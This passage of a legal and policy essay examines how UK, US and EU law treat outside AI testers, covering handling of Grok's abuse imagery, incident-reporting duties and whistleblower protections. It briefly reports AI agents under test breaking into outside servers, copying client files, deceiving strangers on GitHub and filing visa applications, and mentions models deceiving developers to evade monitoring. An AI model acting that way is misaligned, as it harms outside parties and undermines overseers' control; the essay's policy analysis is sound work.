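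Lord Hanson, the minister responsible, calls the measure a "technology testing defence" (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). It also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, so it would apply to the adult pictures in the Grok case. Kerry Smith, the head of the IWF, said the change "could be a vital step" towards making AI products safe before release (Greenberg, *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery*).

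The measure was part of the Crime and Policing Bill, which became law on 29 April 2026. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, gives 29 June as the date the Act would take effect. But governments often bring parts of a large Act into force at different times, so the testing defence may not be in force. There also appears to be no public list of authorised testers. A researcher in Britain should assume that she has no protection until she has written authorisation.

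Even once the scheme is operating, it will mostly help developers and the charities they work with. Bouchaud and the Center examined, without the company's agreement, what a released model had already posted, rather than testing a model before its release. A small foreign nonprofit might struggle to get authorisation for that work. The government could admit independent groups that meet the same security rules as the charities. It has good reason to admit only a few, since each additional tester increases the risk that the images will leak, but a scheme open only to organisations on good terms with developers would miss the companies that least want testing.

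### What evaluators owe the people in the pictures

Uninvited evaluators did not create these pictures, so they owe the people pictured less than a testing firm owes someone whose server its model entered. But they can add to the harm by copying or publishing the pictures. Any copy could leak, and a woman whose altered photograph has spread across X could be hurt again by seeing it in a report, even with her face blurred.

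An evaluator who wants to test the product directly should never use a stranger's photograph. The Reuters reporters used pictures of themselves and of one another, so they could test the product on real people without creating a new victim. Testers cannot do this for images of children, because a child cannot consent and a parent cannot consent on the child's behalf.

Bouchaud rightly kept the images of minors out of the report to avoid further harm. But the report quoted several requests word for word and said they all concerned a single original post by a teenager. Most of the content was still online at the time, so a reader could have searched for the words and found her. A paraphrase would have shown nearly as well that Grok had complied with explicit demands.

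AI Forensics used a Google model to classify its images, and the Center used one from OpenAI. If they used these models through the companies' online services, as most researchers do, they created another problem by sending thousands of sexualised pictures of strangers to those companies. Sorting by machine spares staff from looking at the pictures and makes a large sample practical. A model running on the researchers' own computers would have the same advantages without sending the pictures anywhere, though it might be less accurate.

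An evaluator could hardly contact everyone shown in a sample as large as the Center's, which had some 13,000 sexualised images. Doing so would mean identifying people from their faces, which is itself an intrusion, and many had probably already seen Grok's public reply under their own post. An evaluator who recognises a particular person at risk, such as a schoolgirl whose classmates are sharing a picture, should alert a hotline or the platform rather than try to find her. For adults, a report can explain how to get pictures removed. Since May 2026, US law has required platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. StopNCII.org also lets people create a digital fingerprint of a picture so that participating platforms can block it without anyone having to send it.

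The evaluators also had no duty to X to delay publication, because thousands of users were already exploiting the flaw in public. Publishing immediately gave up very little secrecy that could have protected the people in the pictures, and it may have brought about the restrictions sooner.

Evaluators should still answer X's complaint about method, because a company should be able to check a damaging number. They can make this possible without keeping or circulating any pictures. They can record the address of each post and how they classified it, delete the images, and give the list in confidence to X and the regulator. X holds the originals and can check them against the list. Evaluators should report suspected images of children only to the hotline or the police, because a list of those posts' addresses would help anyone who wanted to find the images.

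## Reporting and whistleblower laws: do they cover outside testers?

The researchers who counted Grok's images had signed no confidentiality agreement with X, so they could publish when they liked. A contracted evaluator that discovers a break-in from its logs may need the developer's consent to tell anyone, unless a statute overrides the contract. Legislators could override such contracts by requiring testers to report certain harm, or by banning retaliation against testers who choose to report it. California, New York and the European Union now have laws that require developers to report AI incidents, but none requires outside testers to report anything. The laws differ more in whom they protect.

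### California's threshold: 50 people or $1 billion

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) calculations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

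Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely.

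The break-ins from Irregular's tests caused far too little damage to meet the $1 billion threshold. The hacked shop in the earlier example lost $60,000, and one incident would have to hit more than 16,000 such shops to reach $1 billion. The deception category requires no victim, but it covers only models that deceive their own developer, and the agents in the UK institute's test deceived strangers on GitHub. On the public facts, SB 53 probably didn't require a report about any of these incidents.

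Testers may report voluntarily, because the Office of Emergency Services must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. But the developer's 15 days to report start only when the developer discovers the incident. If a testing firm finds it first and doesn't tell the developer for a month, the developer's deadline falls a month later.

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, and from using a contract to prevent such a report. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An outside evaluator who does this job for a different employer gets no protection. Early drafts of the bill included contractors, subcontractors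 and unpaid advisers.

Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and must update them every month on the response, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An outside evaluator embedded in the company has no right to use that system. Covered employees who suffer retaliation can ask a court to stop it and can recover their lawyers' fees if they win, according to the bill summary on CalMatters. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure reporting channel but thinks the protections fall short even for employees.

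California's older, general whistleblower law gives testers more protection. It bars employers in every industry from retaliating against employees who tell a government agency or a superior about something they reasonably believe is illegal, as Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. A state appeals court ruled in 2013 that the suspected lawbreaker need not be the employer. A testing firm in California therefore could not lawfully fire an engineer for reporting a developer's suspected crime. But the developer is not the engineer's employer, so it could still cancel the firm's contract.

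### New York: a shorter deadline and no whistleblower clause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final amendments, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, bring the Act into line with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). So the Act's deadline, though shorter than SB 53's, will apply to much the same rare events.

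MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final Act contains neither the third-party audits nor the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. Those provisions might have helped testers most. The state's Department of Financial Services, which will enforce the Act, has broad power to make rules. It could start the 72-hour reporting period when a developer's contracted tester learns of an incident, which would give developers a reason to demand prompt notice from their testers.

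New York's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap. Since 2022 it has protected independent contractors who have no employees, as well as employees. It also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. A freelance tester whom a developer hires directly could therefore sue that developer for retaliation, but a testing firm could not, and the firm's employees could sue only the firm. Copying client records also may not count as a danger to public health or safety.

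### Europe protects a supplier's staff

The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold of harm for reporting. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads to even one death; serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is one of those rights, so a model that copied a European bookkeeper's client files might trigger the duty. The voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines of two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

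This duty also falls on the developer alone, but the EU's whistleblower directive protects far more people than SB 53 does. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to reports about breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, the self-employed, volunteers, trainees and anyone who works under the supervision of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier, so it would cover an engineer at a testing firm. It also protects the company the whistleblower works for, and it counts early cancellation of a service contract as retaliation. It would therefore be unlawful for a developer to drop a testing firm because one of the firm's engineers had gone to the AI Office. None of the American laws gives a testing firm that protection.

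Whistleblowers are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believe that the report is necessary to reveal a breach, and they cannot waive this protection in advance. Those who suffer retaliation can claim compensation under national law. The company then has to prove that it acted for another reason.

The directive still does not clearly cover a telephone call to warn the bookkeeper. It protects reports within an organisation, reports to authorities and, in some circumstances, public disclosure, such as when there is an imminent danger to the public. A private warning to a victim is none of these. In an emergency, an engineer might therefore have better protection for telling a newspaper about a break-in than for warning the victim privately.

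People who test a chatbot at home probably fall outside the EU Whistleblower Directive, because it only protects people who learned of a breach through their work. An engineer fired in San Francisco would also struggle to enforce rights under French or German law.

### Does the AI Act apply to a test?

If the AI Act does not apply to hacking tests, a developer has no duty under it to report a test that goes wrong. The Commission may soon have to say whether the Act applies. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported (via Reuters) that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. According to Bot Mutiny, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission's earlier questions to the two companies covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The Commission may therefore examine how Anthropic supervised Irregular as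 well as what Claude did.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Those who think it does not can point to an exemption for research, testing and development work on a model before a company puts it on the market. Legislators wanted companies to be able to experiment, such as by testing an unfinished model, without having to comply at every step.

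The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Irregular's exercises probably don't meet that definition, even with a live internet connection, because they were meant to be simulations and nobody intended the models to attack a real company. The Commission has a stronger argument in the Act's requirement that developers of the most capable models assess and reduce risks from developing the models, as well as from selling and using them. That requirement would make little sense if everything before release were exempt.

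The answer may differ by incident. A company testing a model already on sale in Europe can make little use of an exemption for work before release. Anthropic's strongest claim to that exemption concerns the unreleased research model in Irregular's tests.

The dispute also affects testers, because a report about an exempt test reveals no breach of the AI Act. This should not deter them for now, since the directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that their report fell within its scope, and that belief is easy to defend while lawyers disagree. If a court sided with the developers, testers would have to rely on another EU law, such as data protection law.

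### The proposed federal whistleblower law

In May 2025 Republican senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The bill would protect employees and independent contractors who tell a regulator, Congress or a responsible person at their company about a breach of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could complain to the Department of Labor, and go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights. The bill would not create a duty to report.

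The bill would help freelance testers more than testing firms because it protects individuals. A developer could still end its contract with a firm whose engineer had spoken up. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What triggers a report | Who must report, and when | Whom it protects | Remedy for retaliation |
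|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | A critical safety incident | The developer, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer's own safety staff | A court order and lawyers' fees |
| RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | The developer, within 72 hours | Nobody, though the state's general law covers employees and some freelancers | None of its own |
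| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | In force | A serious incident | The developer, without undue delay | Employees, freelancers, volunteers, suppliers' staff and the firms they work for | Compensation under national law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill | Nothing: reporting would be voluntary | Nobody | Employees and independent contractors | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

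### What a confidentiality agreement can't prevent

American laws that aren't specific to AI already limit confidentiality agreements. Suppose an engineer at a testing firm in California discovers that a model has entered a bookkeeper's server. Her firm tells the developer, whose lawyers ask everyone to wait. Three weeks later, the bookkeeper still doesn't know. Meanwhile, the developer, a listed company, has told investors that none of its tests has affected outsiders.

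The engineer can talk to a lawyer immediately. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an individual is immune from trade-secret claims for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She could also take the log to the FBI, which often notifies victims of break-ins and could call the bookkeeper.

This immunity covers only trade-secret claims, so somebody might still sue her for breach of contract. It also requires that she at least suspect a violation of law. An accidental break-in may not be a violation, but the statement to investors gives her reasonable grounds to suspect one. The immunity would not cover a call to the bookkeeper, who is neither a lawyer nor an official.

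An outside tester can also go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors. Since 2011 the SEC has prohibited anyone from stopping or hindering a person from contacting its staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies outside employment. In 2024 JPMorgan paid $18 million over agreements that discouraged some of its clients from contacting the SEC.

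The SEC would consider whether the false statement mattered to investors. One copied folder probably wouldn't, but a series of concealed break-ins might. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the main federal law protecting whistleblowers at listed companies also covers employees of those companies' private contractors. So if the engineer reasonably believed that the developer was defrauding its shareholders, her own firm could not lawfully dismiss her for reporting it.

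Courts can also refuse to enforce a promise of secrecy that would hide a crime. In one of the closest precedents for a testing accident, the owners of an oil well hired a firm called Sperry-Sun to survey the well's path, and the firm promised to keep the results confidential. The survey showed that the well ended under a neighbour's land. Sperry-Sun told the neighbour, and the owners sued it for breaking the promise. In 1972 a federal appeals court rejected their claim because enforcing the promise would have discouraged people from revealing crimes.

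Like the engineer, Sperry-Sun learned of the harm through confidential technical work, and it warned the victim directly. But its clients were taking someone else's oil, while the model's break-in was an accident that had already ended. A judge might think the developer's silence was wrong but not criminal, and so enforce the agreement. Calling the bookkeeper is therefore riskier for the engineer than calling the FBI, though it may be faster.

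Federal law also makes it a crime to damage a person's livelihood in retaliation for giving a law-enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. This protects freelancers and volunteers as well as employees, but only prosecutors can enforce it. The engineer's safest course is to see a lawyer the same day and have the lawyer tell the FBI which server the model entered, when, and with what password. The FBI doesn't need the model's name to warn the bookkeeper.

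### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four commitments. Each company will set up internal controls, including some to stop its models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. It will have an internal team check that the controls work and an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them. An independent board committee will receive the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

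An auditor that found a break-in could therefore report it to someone other than the staff responsible. But the accord includes no commitment to tell the government, the public or the people harmed, and it doesn't protect an auditor who tells them. It also has no enforcement mechanism, as Duball notes.

In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, these pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract for an audit with no end date.

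The administration had demanded more in October, after another accident. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The next day the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI companies must report and fix such incidents. It called this a national security obligation but named no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which relays an Axios report.

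The task force is also planning a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Without a statute, it is unclear what the government could do to a company that ignored the demand, though a company that wants federal contracts has reason to comply. A testing firm that reported an incident on its own initiative would have to rely on the same general laws as the engineer.

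### Should testers have a legal duty to report?

A duty to report would let testers report harm without the developer's consent. They would not have to decide whether they had seen a crime, and courts would be unlikely to enforce a contract that forbade the report. Developers could not look for a more discreet tester, because every tester would have the same duty.

Financial auditors already have a duty like this. If the auditor of a listed American company finds a serious illegal act and the company does not deal with it, the auditor must report this to the board. The company then has one business day to inform the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must send the SEC its own report within another business day. Private claimants cannot sue the auditor over what that report contains.

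Listed companies accept this duty because the law requires them to have an auditor, but no American law requires AI developers to give outside testers access. A developer that disliked the duty could run its tests in-house, or give outsiders only a finished model with its safeguards on. This worry is realistic, because the investigators from METR and Redwood admitted that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had affected their report on OpenAI.

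There is little evidence about how developers would react. The UK institute named two developers and kept working with them, and Irregular says it lost no clients over its incidents. But the institute is part of a government, and Irregular published its account only after three of its clients had gone public. No outside tester is publicly known to have reported an AI incident to the authorities over a developer's objection.

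The effect on access would depend partly on who else had the duty. If it applied to whoever ran the test, developers would gain nothing by moving tests in-house, as with strict liability.

The effect of a reporting duty would also depend on what testers had to report. If they had to send a regulator every sign of dangerous behaviour, they would pass on much of what developers most want to keep private, and the regulator would receive many false alarms. A duty to warn the owner of an outside system when a test enters it is much narrower. The warning need only contain facts about the owner's own system. The developer would have to give the same warning, so one prompt notice could satisfy both duties.

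Even a narrow duty could make testers reluctant to look for break-ins. Companies have no right against self-incrimination under the US Constitution, and a firm that reports its own break-in comes close to admitting carelessness. Legislators could bar the use of the warning as evidence against the firm but keep the logs available, so that the victim could still sue. They could also require testers to check for unexpected outside connections within three days of each run, so that no firm could escape the duty by leaving its logs unread.

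The duty to report should not extend to uninvited evaluators who see a public product cause harm. A student who notices a chatbot giving dangerous advice has signed no confidentiality agreement that a statute would need to override, and the threat of a fine would give her a reason to avoid this research.

A duty to warn the owners of hacked systems is worth creating now, because developers would have to give up very little secrecy. Legislators should delay any wider duty to report dangerous behaviour to a regulator until they have also required developers to admit outside testers, because a developer that objected to the duty could otherwise stop inviting them. Europe has come closest to such a requirement, since companies that sign its Code of Practice must usually have outsiders test their models.
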